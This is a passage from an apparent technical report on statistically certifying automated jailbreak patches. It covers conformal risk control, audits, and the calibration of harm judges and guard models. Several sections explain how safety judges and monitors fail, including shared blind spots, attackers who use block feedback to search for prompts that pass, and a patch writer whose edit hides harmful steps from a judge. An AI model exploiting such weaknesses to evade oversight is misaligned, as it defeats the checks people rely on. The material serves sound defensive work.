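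These numbers are minimums. One bad patch in the sample raises the number needed for the 1% limit to 473, and two raise it to 628. A good gate can also fail the test by chance. If 0.5% of its patches are bad, a sample of 299 has a 22% chance of containing none. The sample size needed also depends on the formula. With Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that Kotte (2026) uses as a baseline in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, supporting the 1% limit would take 18,445 patches without a failure. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) warns that a related bound may require prohibitively many expert checks in practice.

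At Sangfor's rate of 15 threats a quarter, collecting 299 patches would take five years and collecting 2,995 would take fifty. The attacks, the judge and the guard model would all change by then. Judge verdicts are much more plentiful, because one red-teaming run produces thousands of responses that people can label. A developer can therefore apply this standard to the claim that an attack is real long before they can apply it to the claim that a patch does no other damage.

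The samples also have to be independent, but patches from the same template are not. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated a comparison of eight equally good AI systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced false differences between the systems in 19% of trials, compared with 3.5% when the tasks were grouped by repository.

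### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration uses labelled cases to convert raw scores into more accurate probabilities. Platt scaling passes the raw score s through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), and chooses a and b to fit the labels. If s is the logarithm of the odds, then a = 0.5 and b = 0 lower a probability of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) to about 0.91 (odds of about 10 to 1). Fitting two numbers takes little data, but the true correction may not follow this curve.

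Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability that the patch is good. Suppose that 96 of 100 patches scored 0.97 are good, 99 of 100 scored 0.98, and 94 of 100 scored 0.99. The last two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both a probability of 0.965. Isotonic regression is least reliable at the top of the scale, where the gate operates. If the 20 highest-scoring patches were all good, it would assign them a probability of 1.00, although 20 good patches in a row are compatible with a bad-patch rate of up to 14%.

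Neither method improves the ranking. Recalibrating the overconfident scorer from the earlier table lowers its top score from 0.99 to 0.92, because 138 of the 150 patches with that score are good. A gate at 0.95 then deploys nothing, which is safe but saves no reviews. Separating the 12 bad patches from the 138 good ones requires new information. Kotte tried to add some by combining several confidence scores with the same kind of curve that Platt scaling uses. The combination had a higher AUC than the best single score in 23 of 34 settings, but the average gain across all 34 was only 0.004, and it never met an error target that every individual score had missed.

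The labelled patches must also have gone through the same selection as those the gate will process. If the pipeline generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will tend to be too high.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any score into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version.

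1. Collect n labelled patches that played no part in building the scorer. Here, n is 99.
2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the scorer gave to the correct label. A patch scored 0.89 gets 0.11 if it is good and 0.89 if it is bad.
3. Choose an error rate α, here 5%. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α) = 95. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new patch, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. A score of 0.89 gives the set {good}, and a score of 0.60 gives {good, bad}.

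A gate can deploy the patches whose set is {good} and send the others to a reviewer.

The set contains the correct label with at least 95% probability if the patches are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old patches and the new one is equally likely. The new patch's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and the set contains the correct label for 95 of them. This guarantee holds even if the scorer is useless, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the sets are then useless too.

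The 95% is an average over all patches, not the success rate among those that the gate deploys. The set {good, bad} is always correct, so every error falls on the remaining patches. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) show that the error rate among single-label sets is

(α − P(empty set)) / P(single label).

If 40% of patches get a single label and none get an empty set, an overall error rate of 5% means an error rate of 12.5% among the single labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a general fix, which is to compute the cut-off only from labelled cases that would have passed the same selection.

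Rare failures make this worse. If 4% of patches are bad, a system that labels every patch "good" is right 96% of the time, so it satisfies the 95% guarantee while deploying every bad patch. The usual remedy is to calibrate separately on the bad patches, so that at most 5% of them get a prediction set that leaves out "bad". This takes at least 19 known bad patches, or about 475 labelled patches at a 4% rate. *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (2022) notes that calibrating by label also protects against changes in how common each label is. The number of bad patches that get through still depends on how many the generator writes, with about 2 getting through if it writes 40 and about 20 if it writes 400.

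Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) built a deferral system on these sets in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*. It accepts the model's answer when the set has one label. Otherwise, it sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling apart the labels in the set, so a team can add or remove experts without retraining. On photographs in ten categories, the models alone were right 91% to 93% of the time and the best expert 99.0%. The system reached 99.2% to 99.5% while sending 49% to 64% of the images to people. It used 1,500 labels per expert, compared with 50,000 for the learning-to-defer methods, and its accuracy was within about 0.3 points of the best of them.

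The small number of labels is attractive for a patch gate, but choosing among experts would require finer labels than good and bad, such as "misses variants" and "blocks customers". The results also don't show that α limits errors. Bary and colleagues tried many values of α and kept the one with the highest accuracy on 700 labelled images, so they used it to tune how much to defer.

### Conformal risk control

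Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *Conformal Risk Control* to any bounded loss that can only fall as the rule becomes stricter. For a patch gate, the loss can be 1 if a patch is bad and the gate deploys it, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold never adds a loss. If k(t) of the n labelled patches are bad and score at least t, the developer chooses the lowest threshold t for which

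(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next patch as a failure. With 999 labelled patches and α = 1%, up to 9 of them may be bad and score above the threshold. If the patches are exchangeable, the probability that the next one is bad and deploys automatically is at most 1%.

Researchers have applied this to gates for language models. The gate in *Taming Variability* (2025) can release, withhold, regenerate or escalate an output, and *CORA* (2026) limits the rate of harmful actions an agent takes on a phone.

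The 1% in the patch example is a share of all patches, including those that go to reviewers. If only 300 of the 999 patches score above the threshold, the 9 bad ones are 3% of what the gate deploys. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) distinguish marginal risk from selective risk. Let L be the loss from deploying a case, and let ψ be 1 if the system deploys it and 0 if not. The marginal risk is E[Lψ], and the selective risk is E[ΣLψ / max(1, Σψ)], the average loss per deployed case. They recommend marginal risk for a fixed budget of total harm and selective risk when the system should deploy only low-risk cases. The cost formula in the previous section requires selective risk because it compares the chance that a given patch is bad with the cost of reviewing it.

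*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that selective risk is harder to control because the number of deployed cases also varies. Selective risk can rise when the gate becomes stricter. If a higher threshold removes 100 good patches and no bad ones, a larger share of the deployed patches is bad. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its target by almost any amount when a stricter rule can increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) recovers a guarantee for such losses when the labelled sample is large compared with the number of candidate thresholds. Bai and Jin control selective risk directly, assuming only exchangeability.

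The guarantee is also an average over the labelled samples a developer might have drawn. With 99 labelled patches and no failures, the formula permits a 1% target, because 1/100 is 1%, whereas the earlier calculation required 299 patches. If many developers ran the procedure, their average risk would be at most 1%, but some would draw samples with unusually few failures and set their thresholds too low. A developer with one gate usually wants the stronger assurance that the earlier calculation gives.

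Kotte's procedure provides a statistical guarantee for selective risk by testing thresholds from the strictest downward and stopping at the first one that fails. Kotte applied it to tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, in 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. With the most efficient of three bounds, it approved a threshold in 80 combinations, and none exceeded its target on the test data. Most of the others had no realistic chance of approval because the models were often wrong on a third to four-fifths of cases. If a share μ of all outputs are wrong and the target is α, a system with a perfect score must still withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them. This minimum may be small for patches. If 3.8% of patches are bad and the target is 1%, it is 2.8%, so poor ranking and a shortage of labels are likely to restrict automatic deployment more.

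### When new patches differ from the labelled ones

Exchangeability fails when new kinds of attack appear. In the mildest case, called covariate shift, the mix of patch types changes but each type is as likely to be bad as before. Suppose 90% of the labelled patches dealt with role-play attacks and 10% with encoded text, and the two are now equally common. Importance weighting counts each role-play patch as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 patches and each encoded-text patch as 0.5/0.1 = 5. If 1% of role-play patches and 6% of encoded-text patches are bad, the estimated rate rises from 1.5% to 3.5%. The weighted estimate is less precise, because 1,000 patches with these weights carry about as much information as 360 without them.

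Weighting can't help with a type that is missing from the labelled set. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' runs into 48 types by length, task and tool use, and required five labelled successes and five labelled failures for each type. The types that met this standard covered 21% of new cases with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. Where there are no labels, they recommend reporting a range. If 20% of new patches belong to types with no labels, and bad patches of the other types make up 1% of all new patches, the overall rate of bad patches could be from 1% to 21%.

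Attackers who adapt after a patch goes live cause a more serious problem, because later cases then depend on what the gate deployed. Online recalibration adjusts the threshold after each outcome. Adaptive conformal inference, for example, is meant to tighten it slightly after errors and relax it slightly after successes. This works best when change is gradual. When Kotte split datasets by date or source, a fixed threshold missed its error target in 15 of 25 settings and an adaptive one missed it in 1. When the threshold came from one dataset and the test cases from another, both missed it in 14 of 16 tests.

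A monitor that received the true outcome of every case, including those it withheld, met all 16 targets because it withheld every case it could not certify. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee meeting its targets under arbitrary change if it releases any cases and receives outcomes only for those. Outcomes for patches also arrive late, and the threshold doesn't change until somebody notices the damage. A staged release might reveal some failures sooner.

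Replacing the judge or the main model immediately breaks exchangeability. If the judge changes, the developer can run the new one on archived patches and reuse their labels. If the main model changes, the developer has to retest and relabel the archived patches, because a filter rule that protected the old model may not protect the new one. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which calibrates its gate once with isotonic regression, includes a variant that discards old certifications when performance drops sharply.

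Correcting a judge's results with error rates measured on an old model can make the estimate worse if those rates change on the new model. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of successful attacks on the old model and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones. On the new model, it still wrongly flags 10% but catches only 60%, and the true attack success rate is 20%. The judge therefore flags 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% of attacks, which happens to match the true rate. The standard correction subtracts the assumed false positive rate and divides by 0.9 − 0.1, which lowers the estimate to 12.5%.

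In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time. Judges' error rates also vary widely in practice. In figures the paper cites for web agents, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. A new model that takes more steps per task could therefore invalidate a judge's error rates even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

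### Labels only for reviewed patches

The gate's routing also limits which patches get labels, because automatically deployed patches rarely get one. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) study this problem in settings such as pre-trial release, where past decisions leave some outcomes unobserved. They argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in such settings.

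Importance weighting, for instance, needs every kind of case to have some chance of being labeled. Patches above the threshold have no such chance, so there are no labeled examples of them to weight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using consistency among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If reviewers have always approved a certain kind of patch, a developer could treat similar unreviewed patches as good. This fails when the reviewers all overlook the same damage, as they might with a filter rule whose harm appears only in live traffic.

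### Rare types with severe failures

Even when a guarantee is correct, one group of patches can be much riskier than the average. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, and its weakest form puts all cases in one group. Suppose 1,000 patches score 0.99 and 10 are bad, so the scores are perfectly calibrated on average. If 950 are filter rules and 50 are fine-tuned models, with 5 bad patches in each group, then 10% of the fine-tuned models are bad, rather than the 1% their scores imply. With the losses used earlier, 20 for a bad filter rule and 1,000 for a bad fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned models cause 5,000 of the 5,100 units of harm.

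A random sample could easily miss this. Only about 15 of 299 patches would be fine-tuned models, and there is roughly a one in five chance that none of the 15 is bad. Setting a separate threshold for each type solves this problem, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a form of conformal prediction whose guarantee holds within each category. But each type then needs its own labels. Showing that fewer than 1% are bad takes at least 299 patches of each type, or 1,196 for the four kinds of patch. Bad fine-tuned models can do serious harm, so they need a limit nearer 0.1%, which takes 2,995 patches. Few developers will have that many, so it is safer to send every fine-tuned model to review.

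### Random audits

Random audits supply the missing labels. The developer sends a random share of the automatically deployable patches to careful review and records each patch's chance π of selection. Each bad patch the auditors find counts as 1/π bad patches. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) calls this weighting the standard correction when inspections are selective but their probabilities are known. The resulting estimate of the number of bad patches is right on average, even if the confidence scores are badly wrong. Ameur and colleagues combined random audits with the judge's verdicts and kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points, in the same benchmark where fixed error rates gave errors of up to 24.5 points.

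In an invented example, a large developer deploys 4,000 patches automatically in a year and wants fewer than 2% of each type to be bad. Retrained classifiers can do more damage than filter rules, so the developer audits them more often.

| Patch type | Deployed | Audited | Bad in audit | Estimated total bad | Estimated rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rules | 3,600 | 360 (1 in 10) | 2 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
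| Retrained classifiers | 400 | 200 (1 in 2) | 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 3.0% | 5.8% |

The estimated rate of bad patches is 1.4% without weights (8 in 560 audits) and 0.8% with them (32 in 4,000). Filter rules meet the 2% limit but classifiers don't, so the developer considers raising the classifiers' threshold to 0.98. Of the 200 audited classifiers, 120 scored at least that high and 1 of those was bad, which gives an upper bound of 3.9%. Even if none had been bad, the bound would be 2.5%, and getting it below 2% would take 149 audits with no bad patches. The developer therefore sends all retrained classifiers to review and keeps deploying filter rules automatically. Every classifier now gets a label, so evidence for resuming automatic deployment of classifiers builds up faster.

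The audits must be more careful than ordinary reviews. If auditors miss a quarter of bad patches, the true rate is closer to 1.1% than 0.8%. Hiding the confidence score from auditors removes one source of automation bias.

The limits in the table are valid if the developer calculates them once, at a time fixed in advance. A developer who recalculates after every audit and acts as soon as the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Ameur and colleagues checked ordinary 95% intervals after each of 3,000 cases, and the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of simulations. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

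Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) use the same idea to set thresholds in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, with a language model's safety classifier as one possible use. Their method resembles a bet that the gate is safe. The stake starts at 1, and each patch multiplies it by

1 + λ(θ − A·Y/π),

where θ is the limit on the bad-patch rate, A is 1 if the developer audits the patch, Y is 1 if the patch is bad, and λ is the size of the bet. The developer accepts the threshold when the stake reaches 20. If the gate exceeds the limit, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there, however often the developer looks.

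With a 1% limit and an audit of every patch, the largest permitted bet raises the stake to 20 after 299 good patches, the same number as the one-time test requires. But a single bad patch reduces the stake to zero permanently. With λ = 0.5, about half the largest bet, reaching 20 takes 601 good patches. A bad patch then roughly halves the stake, and recovering the loss takes about 137 more good patches. Auditing one patch in ten with the largest bet still takes about 300 audits, but they are spread over 2,995 deployed patches, so the wait is ten times as long.

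The chance of an audit can also depend on everything seen so far, as in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). The benefit may be modest. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, giving every case the same chance of an audit produced only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation.

These guarantees assume that the bad-patch rate stays constant. Ameur and colleagues explicitly exclude updates to the agent, and Xu and colleagues assume that every case comes independently from the same distribution. If the rate changes, averaging in old audits can hide the change. Suppose a gate has passed 600 audits without a failure, and its bad-patch rate then jumps to 5%. The next 60 audits will find about 3 bad patches, which is only 0.5% of the 660 total. Checking the latest 60 separately would show the jump, but 60 audits are too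 few to certify a low rate. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the rate would be 4.9%. A developer therefore needs the long record to justify automatic deployment and the recent audits to decide when to restrict it.

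## Measured calibration of the judges that score attacks

Researchers have learned more about judges' scores than about any other part of a patch's confidence, because responses are much easier to collect and label than patches. Many of their findings are discouraging, especially for responses to jailbreaks.

### Where the scores come from

The pharmacy's judge gave the stage-play attack a confidence of 0.98. A pipeline can get such a number from token probabilities, a percentage in the judge's output, agreement among several judgements, or repeated runs of the attack.

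A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) have a model answer a question about harm with a 1 or a 0 and use P(1)/(P(1) + P(0)) as the score. If "1" has a probability of 0.57 and "0" has 0.03, the score is 0.57/0.60 = 0.95. The model has to generate only one token, but providers of closed models often withhold the probabilities.

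The method also fails when the judge reasons before answering. The reasoning usually determines whether the judge then writes 1 or 0, so the probability is near 0 or 1 even if the reasoning expressed many doubts. For reasoning models, Martin and Roger instead ask the judge to state a score between 0 and 100.

A pipeline can also query one judge several times, or several judges once each, and use the share of verdicts that agree as the confidence score. If nine out of ten verdicts are "harmful", the score is 0.9. This method detects uncertainty only when it makes the verdicts vary, so a judge that makes the same mistake ten times still gets a score of 1.

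Repeating an attack measures how reliably the prompt works. If the judge flags the responses in eight of ten runs, 0.8 estimates the attack success rate, provided the judge is right. This rate is a poor measure of whether the flaw exists. An attack that works one time in ten is still real, but a pipeline that treated 0.1 as low confidence in the flaw would discard it.

### Two ways to measure the error

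The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N scored responses into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average score s in each bin with the share a that is actually harmful. With n responses in a bin,

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |a − s|,

where the sum runs over the bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each response's score p and its label y, which is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not:

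Brier = (1/N) · Σ (p − y)².

The best possible ECE and Brier score are both zero. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to 60 responses, 51 of them harmful, and 0.40 to another 40, 12 of them harmful. The harmful shares are 0.85 and 0.30, so both bins are off by 0.10 and the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.17. A useless judge that gave all 100 responses 0.63, the overall harmful share, would have an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.23. The first judge has the better Brier score because that metric reflects how well a judge separates harmful responses from harmless ones, as well as its calibration.

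Small samples inflate the ECE because chance differences in each bin add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated judge gave 0.9 to only ten responses, the average gap in that bin would be about 0.07.

### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on the output of real attacks. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The StrongREJECT judge screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 flagged responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only 1,437 (22%) scored 3 or more, the cut-off for harm.

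Four other judges then scored 2,746 of these responses. Half were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and on average the judges were right less than 60% of the time. Their accuracy depended on the model under attack. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without disguise, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the judge JailJudge had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Recalibration doesn't change how the scores rank responses, so it can't turn scores like these into a useful gate.

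The judges would have done better on a random sample of attack attempts. Most attempts end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise, and StrongREJECT had already removed most of those. A patching pipeline selects responses in the same way, because it writes patches only for those that a judge has flagged. A second judge at the gate would therefore face the same kind of difficult cases as the four judges in the study.

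Judges' mistakes also inflate the measured success of some attacks. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, and it usually counts as successful if the judge flags any response. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still produce about ten flagged responses in 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses before concluding that an attack works. This protects against occasional errors, but not against a judge that always misclassifies a certain kind of answer.

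All four judges were specialised safety classifiers, and general models may do better. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* reports that asking a general model whether a user's question was harmful worked much better than using specialised products. Some of those products caught almost none of the harmful questions that were asked directly or written in base64, a common text encoding. But its benchmark tested questions rather than responses, so it doesn't show how well general models recognise a successful attack.

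### Overconfident guard models

A judge that is often wrong does less damage at a confidence gate if its confidence scores are low. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured token-probability scores for nine open guard models on public datasets and found that, for several models, most verdicts had a confidence above 90%. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for classifying responses (MD-Judge). The researchers describe anything over 10% as poor. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across datasets.

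Calibration was worse under jailbreaks, particularly for prompts. On prompts from attacks such as GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a request, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that ordinary classifiers' confidence also becomes less reliable as the data shift.

Most of that error must come from scores that were too low for verdicts that were mostly correct. An F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 14 points of the ECE. The direction of the error matters for a gate because scores that are too low waste reviewers' time, while scores that are too high let bad patches through. A developer can't tell from the ECE alone which is happening.

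Calibration on responses depended on which model wrote them. Llama-Guard2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. Each figure covers only part of one dataset, so chance probably explains some of the difference. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes the main model to fix a flaw should recheck the judge's calibration on the fine-tuned model's answers.

Liu and colleagues also tested guard models on blank responses. Llama-Guard3's average probability that a blank response was safe was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones. A judge influenced by the prompt in this way could keep reporting the pharmacy attack as a success after a patch had reduced the assistant's answer to a one-line refusal.

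Recalibration by temperature scaling helped only slightly. This method divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and a constant above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5. Liu and colleagues chose the constant on one dataset and applied it to the others, as a developer facing a new attack might have to. The average ECE on responses fell by at most 3.3 points for eight of the nine guard models, and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

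### Training a guard model to predict probabilities

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower errors from a guard model trained to give probabilities. The same opening words can lead to a safe answer or a harmful one, so the guard model estimates the risk while the answer is still being written. To create its training targets, the researchers let another model write the first few tokens of an answer, sampled 16 ways of finishing it, and used a judge to mark each one safe or unsafe. The target was the fraction marked unsafe, so 12 out of 16 gave a target of 0.75. The guard model learned to predict this target from the probabilities that the other model gave to possible tokens at each step.

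On one dataset of prompts to Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 and a Brier score of 0.014, compared with 0.098 and 0.115 for the strongest alternative. Across nine model-dataset combinations, it reduced the average Brier score by 79.6% and the average ECE by 71.9% relative to the best alternative. When used to stop answers after ten tokens, it kept the success rate of six jailbreak methods at or below 1%.

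These Brier scores look better than ordinary ones partly because the target is a share instead of 0 or 1. When the true risk is 0.5, even a perfect forecast has an ordinary Brier score of 0.25, but its expected score against a share of 16 samples is only about 0.016. The test also favored ProbGuard, because its training prompts came from the same three sources as the test prompts and the same judge marked the answers in both. Many of the alternatives classify finished text and were not trained to forecast how an answer would end.

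A bigger problem for a patch gate is that ProbGuard's targets came from a judge model rather than from people. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless scene in all 16 samples, ProbGuard's target score for that scene is 1. Its low error therefore shows that it predicts the judge's verdicts accurately, which is useful only if those verdicts are right.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, make the strongest case for a judge that decides when it is confident and escalates the rest. They compared its verdicts with people's preferences between two answers, not with people's judgments of harm.

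The confidence score comes from a method called simulated annotators. The method queries the judge five times, each time showing it five example choices made by a different person, and averages the resulting probabilities. The table shows the results with GPT-4-turbo as the judge on conversations with a chat assistant and summaries.

| Source of the score | ECE, chat | AUC, chat | ECE, summaries | AUC, summaries |
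|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated percentage | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random example choices | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, real people's choices | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Token probabilities and stated percentages were about equally overconfident, but the stated percentages ranked the verdicts barely better than chance. Most of the improvement in calibration remained when the examples were chosen at random, which suggests that varying the prompt and averaging helped more than imitating particular people. A developer could try random examples with averaging on a harm judge without collecting several people's labels for every example.

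To set the threshold, Jung and colleagues tested values from the strictest downward on labelled cases, much as Kotte did. Their guarantee is

P(verdict matches the human majority | score ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled cases. In the main test on summaries, they set a target of 90% agreement with δ = 0.1 and used 500 labelled cases. A cheap judge went first and passed doubtful cases to a stronger one, with GPT-4-turbo last. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system met its target 90.8% of the time and decided 55.7% of the cases. The remaining 44.3% would need a person.

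Accepting every GPT-4-turbo verdict with a raw score of at least 0.90 decided 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of the splits. Applying the same rule to all three judges in sequence never met the target. A gate that treats an unchecked score of 0.90 as a 90% chance of being correct could fail in the same way.

The guarantee covers agreement with majority preference on new cases from the same source as the labelled ones. It doesn't cover new kinds of jailbreak. A 90% target is also low for patches, but with the same δ, supporting 99% agreement would take at least 230 cases above the threshold with no disagreements. People may not agree that often about harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rechecked 90 of its outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

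Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a chain in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a more accurate one. The first classifier can raise more false alarms without blocking users, since the second can correct them, but a harmful exchange that the first passes as safe never reaches the second. Jung and colleagues' system instead sends on any doubtful verdict, whether "harmful" or "safe". This suits a gate for patches better because a missed attack can make a useless patch look successful.

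### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic has measured a judge on its own products. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the system has already processed the conversation.

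On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the reference is another classifier, these figures measure agreement between the two systems. Harm that both miss doesn't count against either, and a correct flag on a conversation the reference missed counts as a false positive. Anthropic says self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that its other methods missed, so some of the apparent false positives may be correct.

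Training may also have increased the agreement. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, reports that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the training examples. Further training then rewarded Claude for giving priorities close to that model's. If the reference classifier shares some of that model's blind spots, Claude could have learned those too.

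Another reason for caution when a model assesses its own work is that models often give an action a lower risk score when they have just taken it than when someone presents it to them separately. However, a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* reports that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful.

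The share of correct flags also depends on how common harm is, as in Noumi and colleagues' example of rare jailbreaks. If the reference is always right and one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of self-assessment's flags would be correct. With the same error rates, 95% would be correct in a red-teaming run where one response in five is harmful. A developer who calibrated the judge on that run would be badly overconfident in its scores on live traffic.

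### When the judges share their mistakes

A developer might use one family of models to generate attacks, judge them and write the patches. Suppose these models tend to miss dangerous instructions inside a story. The patch writer tries 20 edits to the pharmacy's system prompt, and one of them makes the assistant present the forging steps as a character's memories. The judge misses the steps, so the measured attack success rate falls to zero and the pipeline picks that edit as the best. Each additional edit the patch writer tries is another chance for this to happen.

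Attackers can search for the same blind spots. GCG-REINFORCE, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, uses a judge's scores to guide its search for a working prompt, and JailJudge's lowest AUC, 0.48, was on responses to it. 凤凰网 reports a related problem with self-assessment. When Anthropic tested it as a filter that blocked answers immediately, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what triggered a block and try something else. Anthropic instead uses it in the background, where attackers don't get this feedback.

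A panel of judges may not solve this. Kohli's nine models shared many mistakes on ordinary sentences, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar overlap on attacks. The judges' average scores had no clear relationship with human ratings, and on several harmful requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three had all misclassified. For three of the four judges, it was between 17% and 30%, compared with 51% to 59% on all responses. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would have been the same on both sets. Some of the drop may come from mistakes in the human labels, since one wrong label can make all four judges look wrong.

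At least three of the four judges derive from Llama models, which may explain part of the overlap. A more varied panel might do better on attacks, although Kohli's models came from seven families and still shared many errors. None of these studies varied the families of the attacker, judge and patch writer together, so the added risk of using one family for all three is unknown. A panel can still help find doubtful cases, since disagreement among its judges is a good reason to send a patch to a person, but their agreement is weak evidence for deploying it.

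Even an accurate harm judge supports only the first of the three claims behind a patch's score, that the attack is real. It can help test the second by scoring the patched system's answers, but only for attack variants that somebody has tried. Testing the third claim, that nothing else broke, means asking a different question, such as whether the assistant has turned away a customer with a legitimate request. A developer can't assume that a harm judge will answer that question correctly. When Martin and Roger trained a model to recognise requests for harm and then asked it whether the user was French, it kept answering "yes" for the harmful requests. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this.

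## Experiments with automatically written safety fixes

Developers need to test a patched system to show that the patch works and does no other damage. Usually the pipeline that wrote the patch also runs those tests. A few experiments have also tried automatically written fixes on material the pipeline had not used. Most of the fixes helped there too, but often by less than in the pipeline's own tests, and sometimes with side effects that the acceptance rule was meant to prevent. Developers already train production models in similar loops. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6.

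### Filter rules that deploy at once

In Slater's system, GPT-4o checks every answer before the user sees it. If it finds harm, it blocks the answer and sends the case to GPT-4 Turbo, which writes a filter rule. The system deploys the rule immediately if it passes the format check. If the rule fails, the system adds a strict similarity rule instead, so every detected attack produces a rule.

Slater ran five trials with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and on average 0.27% of the attacks succeeded. That rate is for the whole system, and it is low mostly because of GPT-4o. Slater acknowledges that it would stay low with the rules switched off. The rules mainly add speed, since they take about 15 milliseconds and GPT-4o takes about a second.

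To test the rules, Slater let the system learn from 260 of the requests, froze the 159 rules it had written and ran the other 260. The rules alone blocked 178 of them, or 68.5%, and GPT-4o caught all but one of the remaining 82. Only 45 of the 159 rules blocked any of these new requests. Both sets came from the same collection of mostly direct requests. Slater did not try attacks that were encoded or spread over several messages, and the rules would probably stop fewer of those.

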